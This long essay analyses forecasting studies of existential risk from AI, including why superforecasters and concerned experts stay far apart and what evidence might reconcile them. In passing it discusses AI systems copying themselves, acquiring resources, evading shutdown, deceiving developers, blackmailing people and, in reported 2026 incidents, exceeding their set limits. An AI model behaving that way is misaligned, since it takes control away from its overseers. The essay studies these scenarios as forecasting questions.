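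The value of discrimination is the amount by which learning the answer to a question is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. If their forecasts are *a* and *b*, their disagreement is KL(*a*, *b*) + KL(*b*, *a*). For Blake and Yael, this is 0.493 now, 0.696 if the answer is yes and 0.401 if it is no. They also disagree about the chance of a yes, so Rosenberg and colleagues use the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected disagreement is then 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.466. The value of discrimination is therefore about 0.026, or roughly 5% of the original disagreement.

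This was the strongest crux the study found. It would do the most to narrow the disagreement in 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, while the runner-up would do the most in seven.

Rosenberg and colleagues also give the result in percentage points, saying that the gap should shrink from 22.7 to 21.48, but their figures for the pair give about 21.7. They seem to have applied the 5.35% fall, which is on the logarithmic scale, to the gap in points. Either way, the best available question would close the gap by about one point.

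In percentage points, even that narrowing depends on whose probability of a yes on the crux one uses. Weighted by Yael's own 31.5%, Yael's two conditional forecasts average 22.9%, which matches Yael's overall forecast, as consistency requires. The expected gap after the answer is therefore still 22.7 points. With Blake's 15%, it is 20.9 points, so the expected narrowing comes entirely from using a lower probability than Yael's.

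The same arithmetic explains why some questions should widen a disagreement. Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, gave a 20% chance that the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Riley would drop to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic with a forecast close to zero, gave a 1% chance that the researchers would change their minds and would ignore them if they did. The geometric mean of Riley's and Claire's odds gives about a 5% chance, so the researchers will probably keep their estimates and Riley will become more worried. The expected gap between Riley and Claire widens from 30 points to about 33.

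People who disagree widely can still share a question whose answer would settle most of their disagreement, though Rosenberg and colleagues suggest this is unlikely, because if such a question existed they would already disagree less. In their example, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and under 1% if it did not, but Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning whether the growth happened would almost completely reconcile them. No such question turned up in the 2023 study, because the groups' forecasts stayed far apart whichever answer they assumed.

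The skeptics might still learn a good deal from the question of whether testers will find dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the value of information using one group's estimate of the chance of a yes and the other group's conditional forecasts. If the concerned group is right about that chance, the skeptics should expect to learn about 120 times as much from the question as they think.

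These rankings depend on unstable estimates. Participants estimated the risk that would follow if AI caused two increasingly deadly or costly disasters by 2030. The concerned group's median was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour, so the group first treated the disasters as a reason to worry more and later as a reason to worry less. Individual answers in that group ranged from 6% to 90%. Some participants thought such a disaster would lead governments to act, which may explain part of the spread.

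Participants may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. The concerned group mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet three of them lowered theirs during the study because governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously. With 11 people in each group, chance could also have changed much of the ranking. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from their participants, the order of most of the skeptics' questions was mostly noise, though the concerned group's top few questions kept their places.

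### The next thousand years

The groups looked much closer when the organisers asked about a wider range of harms over a longer period, a thousand years. These harms included extinction caused by AI or by people using it, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in the typical person's well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that at least one of the harms would happen in that time, and the skeptics gave 30%.

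| When one of these harms first occurs | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the skeptics' column adds up to more than 100%. Spread evenly over the years, the concerned group's forecasts imply a risk of about 0.6% a year until 2100 and 0.05% a year in the next century. That group expects one dangerous transition, after which the survivors are fairly safe. The skeptics' forecasts imply a risk of about 0.1% a year until 2100 and slightly more in the next century.

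The two groups agree less than their totals suggest, because they have different harms in mind. The skeptics put the probability by 2100 at about 0.06% for the three kinds of extinction combined, 1% for the loss of half the population and 6.5% for widespread misery. The concerned group put it at about 15.5% for extinction, 5% for the loss of half the population and 3% for misery. Also, no one has a track record of forecasting over a thousand years.

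Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at most mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about when it would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics said it would never happen.

Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed three skeptics about what would happen during those centuries. The three expected some important tasks to keep needing people, just as the last unsolved problems in driving had delayed self-driving cars. They thought machines would master physical work long after mental work, and that an AI would need physical abilities to gain control of resources. They also thought companies might run out of useful training data or find powerful AI too expensive to use. The skeptics gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, while the concerned group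 gave 4%.

The concerned group replied that an AI would not need robots, because it could act through computer systems or through people it had paid or blackmailed. The group also argued that once machines could do AI research, they would speed up their own development.

Members of the two groups also disagreed about what such an AI would try to do. Skeptics argued that few of the goals an AI might have would require killing everyone, and that violence and deception are inefficient ways to achieve goals. Several concerned participants answered that almost any ambitious goal gives an AI reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, an idea known as instrumental convergence. They thought humans could die as a side effect, much as other species lose their habitat to farms. One added that careful developers would not be enough, because a single system with unlimited aims could do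 the damage unless other systems could stop it.

The concerned group also thought a very good future was more likely. Its median forecast was a 38% chance of a future with powerful AI, no extinction and typical well-being above 8 out of 10, compared with 13.5% for the skeptics, who put more weight on middling outcomes. So part of the disagreement is about how much AI will change the world, for better or worse.

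### Precedent and theory

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the groups also differed over what counts as evidence. Skeptics thought long-range forecasts seldom hold up in a complicated world. Blake did not dismiss the individual steps in the argument for danger, but expected any theory without a firm grounding, for instance in mathematics, to fail in the real world. Gus, another skeptic, distrusted all thought experiments after discussing many of them at college. Three skeptics said they disagreed with the other side mainly about the length of the chain of events leading to extinction.

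The concerned participants did not reject base rates in general. Wesley said that reference classes were less useful for AI than they usually are in forecasting, so he or she argued from the details instead. Pascal thought base rates would be of little help if AI made the economy grow by 15% a year. Wesley also denied that the argument for concern was a long chain of steps. In Wesley's view, people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone if it wanted to, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want.

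Wesley's version is short, but that does not show that the risk is high, because it leaves out the steps the skeptics doubt: whether the thing would want to kill anyone, when it would arrive and whether people could stop it.

The same difference affected the search for cruxes. Four of the concerned group's five most informative questions were about alignment research or tests for dangerous abilities, including one about a theoretical solution to alignment. If experts accepted such a solution, the concerned group's median forecast would fall from 25% to 2%, while the skeptics' would stay at 0.10%. The skeptics would respond more to demonstrations, such as an AI interfering in an election without being told to.

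Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disputed whether this was a difference in worldview. One asked whether the concerned participants trust multi-step arguments on most subjects or only on AI, in which case they might be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. The study does not answer this, because it covered only AI. Another reader suggested that the difference comes from the positions the two sides were defending. Skeptics can point out that nobody has ever built a technology that could kill everyone, while people who predict a break with the past have to explain why it will happen.

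That seems to be a large part of the explanation. It also means that preferring theory in this debate is weak evidence about a person's general habits of mind. But a third reader replied that being harder to argue for doesn't make the concerned group's position more likely to be true. This reader wrote that long arguments about the future have usually been wrong, and that because this one has failed to persuade forecasters with good records, it is probably not good enough to be an exception.

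The 2023 study alone is weak evidence for that last point. Its skeptics had already taken part in the 2022 tournament and kept their forecasts below 1%, so the organisers had in effect selected people the arguments had not persuaded. The tournament is better evidence, because its organisers did not choose superforecasters for their views on AI, and the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by AI was still 0.38%. However, participants had to cover many subjects, and they made their last revisions in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

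## Whether the disagreement is irreducible

After eight weeks of argument in 2023, the concerned and skeptic groups were almost as far apart as before. Calling such a disagreement irreducible can mean that discussion cannot remove it, that no evidence available before the event can, or that no evidence ever could. The studies of 2022 and 2023 tested only the first claim. Economists and statisticians have worked out when reasonable people must end up agreeing, and their results help to judge the other two.

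### When talking should produce agreement

Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people who start from the same prior and update correctly cannot hold different probabilities for an event if those probabilities are common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when both people know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

Suppose two inspectors each begin with a 50% probability that a dam is cracked. Each privately runs a test that comes out positive 80% of the time if there is a crack and 20% of the time if there isn't. One gets a positive result and moves to 80%. The other gets a negative result and moves to 20%. When they share these numbers, each can work out the other's test result. The two results cancel, so both inspectors return to 50%. The estimate they agree on isn't always the average of their first two, though. If both tests had been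 positive, both inspectors would have said 80%, then moved to 94% on hearing the other's number.

Aumann's proof starts with every situation compatible with what the inspectors openly know. If the first inspector's forecast is common knowledge, she would give the same forecast in each of those situations, so it must equal the average chance of a crack across all of them. The same holds for the second inspector. Since they share a prior, they weight the situations identically, so the two averages are the same and their forecasts must be equal.

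If the inspectors instead start with the priors the two groups began with in 2023, 25% and 0.10%, the positive test moves the worried inspector to 57% and the negative test moves the doubtful one to 0.025%. After they compare results, they return to 25% and 0.10% and stay there. Talking removes the disagreement caused by private evidence but not the part caused by their priors.

The 2023 study looks much like this second case. Its participants argued mostly from published material, so they had little private evidence to reveal, and they started from different priors because they disagreed about which past cases AI resembles. Aumann also assumes it is common knowledge that everyone reasons correctly. The participants doubted each other's reasoning, and someone who distrusts a forecaster's reasoning learns very little from the forecast.

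The shared prior is the assumption economists have disputed most. Its defenders say that two people with the same information should have the same beliefs, so any difference in belief must come from a difference in information. Stephen Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, examined such defences and argued that rationality does not require a shared prior. On his view, two people can hold consistent beliefs and update them correctly but still start from different priors.

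Robin Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, offered a partial reply. A forecaster can ask where her prior came from. If she thinks she would have had the opposite prior had she studied at a different university, and that her choice of university had nothing to do with how dangerous AI is, she has no good reason to prefer her own prior. Hanson's argument implies that two people who keep different priors should also disagree about how they came by them, so they still have something to discuss, though the argument does not settle which prior is right. A skeptic can say that years of scored questions shaped his caution, and an alignment researcher can say that her work with AI systems shaped her worry. Each can then ask whether that experience was a good guide to this question.

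### What shared evidence can do

In *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information*, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins (1962) proved that two people who observe the same growing stream of data will eventually make nearly identical predictions about the rest of it. This holds even if their priors are very different, as long as neither rules out anything the other considers possible.

The table applies Bayes' theorem to the starting medians from 2023 and assumes that the two forecasters agree on how strongly each piece of evidence counts.

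| Shared evidence | Concerned forecaster | Skeptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 against catastrophe | 0.03% | 0.0001% | 0.03 |
| 10 to 1 against | 3.2% | 0.01% | 3.2 |
| None | 25% | 0.10% | 24.9 |
| 10 to 1 for catastrophe | 77% | 1.0% | 76 |
| 1,000 to 1 for | 99.7% | 50% | 50 |
| 100,000 to 1 for | 99.997% | 99% | 1 |

In every row, the concerned forecaster's odds are 333 times the skeptic's, because the same evidence multiplies both by the same factor. Their probabilities nearly agree only when the evidence is strong enough to push both close to 0 or 100%. Moderately alarming evidence triples the gap between their probabilities before stronger evidence closes it. Reassuring evidence narrows the gap from the start.

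Blackwell and Dubins guarantee that opinions merge eventually but do not say how soon. This hardly matters for a coin that people can toss a thousand times, but evidence about a catastrophe that can happen only once may arrive too late. A forecaster can also meet their condition about possibility with a probability so small that the theorem is of little practical use. Claire, the most doubtful skeptic of 2023, put the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The theorem applies because that is above zero, but to reach even odds Claire would need evidence a billion times more likely if the catastrophe were coming than if it were not.

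A forecaster's current probability also limits how much she can expect to change her mind. Her possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, must average to her current forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a skeptic at 0.1% therefore cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance that she will later be above 1%. By the same arithmetic, she can give at most a 0.4% chance that she will ever reach 25%. A forecaster at 25% can consistently give up to a 75% chance that she will come down to 0.1%.

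So the two sides should differ about how the dispute is likely to end. A skeptic who expects it to end expects years to pass without disaster until the concerned group calms down. A concerned forecaster can expect that too, but also sees a substantial chance that events will prove her right. Both can accept that evidence before 2100 could change their minds. A skeptic's low probability implies that strong evidence against his view is unlikely to appear, but it doesn't justify thinking that no evidence could move him.

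Some evidence could settle the matter. If people reach 2100 with a functioning world economy, no existential catastrophe will have happened by then. A catastrophe would be harder to confirm, because extinction would leave nobody to record it, and under the 2023 definition an economic or population collapse counts only if it lasts a million years.

Survival would be only weak evidence about whose probability was better. Forecasters at 20% gave survival an 80% chance, and forecasters at 0.12% gave it 99.88%, so survival is only 1.25 times as probable on the skeptics' view. An observer who had trusted both groups equally would end up favoring the skeptics by about 56 to 44. That observer would also need to know why disaster did not happen. Detailed evidence that advanced systems had never come near to escaping control would make the skeptics look right, while evidence that a few people had stopped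 such a system at the last minute would make survival look more like luck.

### When the same event means different things

Every row of the table assumes that both forecasters interpret the evidence in the same way. Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz proved in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016) that a tiny amount of doubt about what a signal means can keep two people's beliefs far apart forever, even if they see an endless supply of the same signals.

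Suppose testers flag 60% of new AI systems for deceptive behaviour. One forecaster thinks a rate that high is four times as likely if advanced AI is going to be dangerous. Another thinks it is three times as likely if advanced AI is going to be safe, because only cautious developers would pay for such strict tests. If both start with a 50% probability that advanced AI will be dangerous, the first goes up to 80% and the second goes down to 25%. If testers examine thousands more systems, the forecasters will have a more precise estimate of the rate, but they still won't know what a rate of 60% implies about danger, and their disagreement comes entirely from how they interpret it.

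Participants in the 2023 study interpreted several possible events differently. The study's best crux was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Xander, a concerned participant, would have raised their estimate of the risk by ten percentage points if the answer was yes, because it would mean dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Zoe, also in the concerned group, would have worried a little less, because a yes would mean the evaluators were good enough to catch the problem. James, a skeptic, thought that systems might meet the test "only barely", that nothing in it required harm to humans, and that a yes would lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

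Rosenberg and colleagues suggest another way that forecasters answering the same question may forecast different events. Asked about an AI that resists being shut down, a forecaster who expects dangerous AI may picture a system defying powerful governments, while one who doubts the danger may picture a trivial case that technically satisfies the wording.

Forecasters were even more divided about very fast economic growth. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the skeptics gave 2%. The highest forecast among the skeptics was 11.2%, and the lowest in the concerned group was 15%. But six concerned participants thought such growth would lower the risk of catastrophe, and five thought it would raise it. Among the skeptics, two would lower their forecasts of catastrophe if such growth occurred, five would raise them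 and four would not change them. Stella, in the concerned group, reasoned that humanity would have found a way to control the systems producing the growth. Hank, a skeptic, thought that a world sharing the same technology might be easier for AI to disrupt.

This split exists within both groups, so it can't explain why their overall forecasts differ. It does show that people's views may not move closer together after an event, even when they agree that the event is important.

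In most subjects, people learn how far to trust a warning sign by seeing what follows it, as doctors do when they find out which of the patients they screened were ill. Nobody can check a warning sign of human extinction this way. Smaller AI accidents could help, but only if both sides accept that small accidents and extinction would have similar causes. Forecasters who already disagree about which past cases resemble advanced AI would have the same kind of disagreement about this.

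### How the near-term forecasts turned out

Forecasters can also earn each other's trust by being right about events that come sooner. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had known answers, and the organisers scored the forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

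| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four. All four results reflect language models improving faster than people had expected, so they were not independent. If they had been, they would have been about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Counted as one surprise, they favour the experts by about three to one. That is a reason to give the experts more weight on the speed of AI progress, but a modest one, because the experts were also too cautious.

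On climate technology, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate in the first field but less accurate in the second, although the two fields had different experts.

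Across all the resolved questions, neither group was clearly better. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual forecasters, including superforecasters, did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that these rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and there was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

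The tournament's organisers also found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. A skeptic therefore cannot cite these scores to show that good forecasters worry less, and a worried expert cannot cite the AI results to show that people who foresaw progress also foresaw the danger correctly. The scores could not have resolved much of the disagreement, because very few of the 38 questions concerned the kind of event that the two sides disagree about.

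Later short-range forecasts of AI seem to have been closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in a separate survey was nearly right on two AI benchmarks and fairly close on two others, but forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, by 20 percentage points. Judging by the explanations some of them gave, likely causes were that they had not extended the existing trend and that they had expected companies to be reluctant to report high scores on such a test. The tournament's forecasters had to look three years ahead, so the comparison doesn't show that people have become better forecasters, but it does suggest that the errors of 2022 were not a fixed habit.

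More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, providing the first scores for forecasts made about eight years ahead. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The 2026 panel

By 2026, superforecasters as a group no longer expected slower AI progress than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of the institute's standing panel, taken between 20 April and 11 May. Its experts include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. The median superforecaster expected AGI in 2047, and the median expert in 2050.

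Both dates are when panel members expected more than half of the panel to agree that AGI exists, assuming that this happens before 2100. The median estimate of the chance that it would was 80% in both groups. To count as AGI, a commercially available system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. A footnote instead describes AGI as a system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of such tasks, and a respondent who had that wording in mind might give a later date.

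An expert with the median answers would therefore put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2039, 40% (half of 80%) by 2050, and 60% by 2065. For that expert, even odds would come around 2057, not 2050. These numbers are rough because they combine medians that may belong to different people.

The panel also rated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is agriculture, and level 10 is the rise of humans. Experts and superforecasters had answered the same question nine months earlier, and 264 of them answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17.

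Here the two groups' opinions came closer without a debate designed to bring them together. Both had watched the same nine months of AI development, and the superforecasters, who started lower, moved further. This is what one would expect from Blackwell and Dubins if people interpret the evidence in the same way. But the movement was small, and 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

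The 2026 forecasts do not establish that the dispute of 2023 is over. In 2023 the two groups already agreed that AI would probably outperform people at most mental work this century, but they disagreed about how soon it would displace people as the main force shaping the future. The 2026 dates are for systems that do office work better than professionals, and an AI could do that while people kept control of armies, companies and power stations. The experts on the panel are also a broader group than the AI safety researchers of 2023, so their agreement with superforecasters does not show that the two original groups agree.

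### The best crux in late 2026

The crux about copying, acquiring resources and evading shutdown was still open in October 2026. It will resolve as a no at the end of 2030 unless METR or a similar group concludes by then that leading systems can do all three outside a test environment. No such conclusion about all three together appears to be public.

The abilities behind the crux have grown quickly, however. METR also measures the length of software tasks that an AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. At the start of the 2026 survey, the best result was 1.5 hours, and the median panelist expected it to reach between 3 and 4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Developers have also disclosed incidents in 2026 in which AI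 agents went beyond the limits set for them. These incidents bear more directly on the crux than anything available to participants in 2023, but they can be read in both of the ways that Xander and Zoe described, as AI systems escaping control or as people noticing and stopping them.

The expected reduction in a pair's disagreement can depend heavily on how likely a yes is. Flint, a skeptic whose forecast of catastrophe was 1.1%, gave a yes a 1% chance, and Riley, a concerned participant whose forecast was 30%, gave it 55%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would reduce this pair's disagreement by an expected 23% on their logarithmic scale, using a compromise probability of about 10% for a yes. With Riley's 55%, the expected reduction is only about 2%, because a yes would raise Riley's forecast to 35% and Flint's only to 1.3%. If evaluators report the three abilities, Flint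 and Riley will probably be further apart than they were in 2023.

### Explanations other than method

The theorems do not show that the two sides disagree because they differ in how much they trust base rates or causal arguments. Several other explanations would also account for two groups remaining far apart after a long discussion.

Selection probably explains much of the failure to converge. The organisers of the 2023 study picked skeptics whom the 2022 tournament had not persuaded, while most people who work on AI safety have heard the arguments and found them convincing. A debate between people already sorted this way should change few minds, whatever method each prefers. The organisers also looked for good communicators on both sides, a criterion that doesn't select for undecided people. But selection can't explain the whole difference in forecasts, because the superforecasters in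 the 2022 tournament, who were not chosen for their views on AI, also gave low estimates.

Several of the concerned participants in the study had strong public track records on short-range questions, so forecasting skill also does not neatly separate them from the skeptics. If forecasting skill led people to use base rates, and base rates led them to low estimates, those participants should have been skeptics.

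Social trust may also help explain the disagreement. Each group gave most weight to its own peers, but the distrust was not quite mutual. If superforecasters raised their estimates to 5%, the median concerned participant would gain about 0.4% as much information as from a perfect answer. Of the nine skeptics who answered the matching question, seven would not change their forecasts if leading alignment researchers halved theirs. Track records are the obvious way to build trust between the groups, but so far the 2025 scores give neither group a reason to defer to the other about the long run.

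Motivated reasoning is harder to test. Researchers who have built careers on AI safety have a motive to believe the danger is real, and forecasters known for debunking alarming predictions have a motive to doubt it. If Karger and colleagues are right that questions about the distant future encourage motivated reasoning, then finding no link between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk doesn't rule it out, because the bias would appear only on the questions that nobody can score.

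Some evidence suggests that skeptics are not looking for reasons to do nothing. One of them, Gus, wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought the right policy response would be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. People who agree this much about policy have little practical motive to disagree about the probability, though pride and loyalty could still play a part.

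The two sides might also use similar methods but expect change to come at different speeds. If so, the skeptics give a low risk by 2100 mainly because they think dangerous AI will come later. James said he would see the risk substantially differently for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. This explanation would also fit the two groups' similar estimates of the total risk of serious harm from AI over a thousand years.

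The question about economic growth partly tests whether expectations about the speed of AI progress explain the disagreement. If growth above 15% came before 2070, AI would almost certainly have advanced quickly. Given such growth, the concerned group's median risk was 26% and the skeptics' was 0.50%. The ratio between the groups fell from 250 to 52, so speed seems to account for part of the disagreement. But the ratio is still large, and the gap in percentage points hardly changed. Growth is also an imperfect measure of speed, especially since participants disagreed about what it would imply. A better test would be to ask superforecasters and AI safety researchers again for their estimates of extinction by 2100, now that superforecasters expect AGI slightly sooner than experts do. If speed was the main cause, the superforecasters' estimates should have risen substantially.

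The two sides may also hold different causal beliefs. In an earlier version of their podcast study, Koçak and colleagues traced the dispute about existential risk to premises about design and emergence in complex systems, and found little disagreement about moral values. People who stress design think developers will largely determine how an advanced system behaves, while those who stress emergence expect unplanned behaviour that developers may fail to foresee. Both are claims about causes, so someone can hold either without relying on base rates.

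This part of the disagreement is the easiest to test before any catastrophe. Researchers can train AI systems, predict how they will behave in new situations and count how often the predictions fail. Both sides could accept the count. They would still have to decide whether far more capable systems would fail in the same way, and there they would disagree again, because the skeptics distrust long arguments and the concerned group distrusts old precedents.

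## Ways of exchanging forecasts that combine or separate the methods

Suppose two forecasters study the same catastrophe and agree on almost everything. Both think the best reference class implies a 0.1% risk this century. Both think that if the argument for a certain causal pathway is sound, the risk is 30%. But one gives the pathway argument a weight of 1% and the other gives it 70%, and each takes the weighted average:

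0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.4%

0.70 × 30% + 0.30 × 0.1% ≈ 21%

The two forecasters disagree only because they weight the methods differently, so refining the other numbers would not bring their answers much closer. If they cut the base rate to 0.01%, their answers would be 0.31% and 21%. If they halved the pathway estimate instead, their answers would be 0.25% and 10.5%, still a factor of more than 40 apart.

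The weight is the chance that the pathway argument is sound, as in Ord and colleagues' formula for arguments that may be flawed. The forecasters also have to use the same averaging method. If they took the weighted geometric mean of the odds instead, they would get 0.11% and 6.5%.

### Evidence about the weight

To agree on how much weight to give the argument, the forecasters need to know how often arguments of this kind turn out to be right. If someone collected 200 detailed arguments that a new technology would cause an unprecedented disaster, and two had proved correct, a weight near 1% would be sensible and a weight of 70% would need special justification. But no such collection exists, and it could never include a correct prediction of extinction.

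The argument's implications for earlier events are more useful. Suppose the forecasters agree that some event in the next few years has an 80% chance if the pathway argument is sound and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the event happens, both forecasters' odds that the argument is sound quadruple. The table shows how their estimates change after one, three and five such events, provided that the events are independent given whether the argument is sound.

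| Successful predictions | First forecaster's weight | First forecaster's risk | Second forecaster's weight | Second forecaster's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.4% | 70% | 21% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 1.3% | 90% | 27% |
| 3 | 39% | 12% | 99% | 30% |
| 5 | 91% | 27% | over 99.9% | 30% |

If three predictions failed instead, the second forecaster's estimate would fall to 1.2%. So a few well-chosen questions could settle the dispute, as long as both people say beforehand what the argument implies about each one. Formats for exchanging forecasts differ in how well they get people to do this.

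Forecasters can also check how well causal arguments have predicted outcomes that are now known. The specialists who forecast nuclear proliferation in 1988 and 1997 were right to rely on causal arguments. But they were reasoning about a well-understood technology, so their success only weakly supports giving a high weight to an argument about machines that nobody has built.

### Starting from a base rate and adjusting

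Tetlock advises forecasters to start from a base rate and adjust it cautiously. The same person supplies both the frequency and the reasons why the case differs, so the two methods are combined in a single probability. The people known for forecasting this way have an excellent record. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) report in *False Dichotomy Alert* that, on more than 400 questions over four years of the IARPA tournament, their forecasters' average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of the official control group, rival research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

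In this procedure, the size of the adjustment serves as the weight. Going from 0.1% to 0.4% multiplies the odds by four, and going from 0.1% to 21% multiplies them by about 266. Forecasters in the tournament had no practice with adjustments as large as the second, because the likely answers lay between 10% and 90%, and even going from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by only 81. The advice to adjust cautiously therefore favours the low forecast in the example, although it comes from questions on which cautious adjustments were nearly always enough.

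Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested whether superforecasters' selection and training prepare them for very rare events, and they expect the benefit to shrink toward zero as events become rarer. Deciding when to stop adjusting also takes judgment. In Mechanical Dolphin's interview *The Only Winning Move* (2020), Scoblic called knowing when to stop adding new information an art, and said that good forecasters are in some ways naturally better at it. Two people who disagree can compare their adjustments one by one to find where they differ, but this doesn't determine whether either should change their forecast.

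### Conditional trees

A conditional tree starts with today's probability of a catastrophe and branches at events that would raise or lower it. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used such trees to look for better forecasting questions about AI. Between May 2022 and October 2023 they interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person first estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The interviewers then asked for events, each at least 10% likely, that would change this estimate a lot, usually at three successive dates. They promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

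The team turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for resolving them. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The 13 questions kept after this round went into a longer survey, in which the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes per question and 11 worried experts each answered a random few. The average estimate of the probability of extinction was 0.25% among the superforecasters and 16.8% among the experts.

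The table gives the average answers for five questions. The last two columns give each group's expected learning (the value of information from the 2023 study) as a percentage of a perfect answer.

| Event | Chance: superforecasters | Chance: experts | Expected learning: superforecasters | Expected learning: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 16% | 37% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
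| By 2030, after a costly incident, developers or experts conclude that a top laboratory's AI behaved deceptively | 32% | 66% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| By 2030, experts think pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be feasible at low cost | 39% | 25% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| By 2050, developers have to shut down an expensive AI that sought power | 38% | 54% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, no AI is both highly capable and well aligned | 34% | 46% | 0.4% | 14.7% |

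Superforecasters judged the interview questions that resolve by 2030 to be, on average, nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting sites. This advantage is real, but the popular questions are a fairly weak comparison because people on those sites don't choose questions for what they reveal about extinction. The experts expected to learn more from a popular question about whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040 (4.2%) than from several of the interview questions.

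Single answers also had a large effect on the rankings. One superforecaster gave the first event in the table a 0.5% chance, but would raise their estimate of the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if the event happened. That person's expected learning was 25% of the maximum, which accounted for most of the group's 3.6%. After correction for the number of comparisons, the differences between the superforecasters' scores for individual questions were not statistically significant.

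In the last row, the two groups would change their estimates in opposite directions. If no capable and aligned AI exists by 2070, the experts would on average multiply their estimate by 1.5, while the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters assumed such a world would have no AGI at all.

The answers to the questions can change the weight only if the two sides expect different answers, and here they expected rather similar ones. The worried experts gave the deceptive-AI event a 66% chance and the superforecasters gave it 32%, so if it happened, it would favour the experts by about two to one. If the first, second and fourth events in the table were independent and all happened, they would favour the experts by about 6.8 to 1, raising a weight of 1% on the experts' view to 6.4%. If none of the three happened, the result would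 favour the superforecasters by 3.6 to 1.

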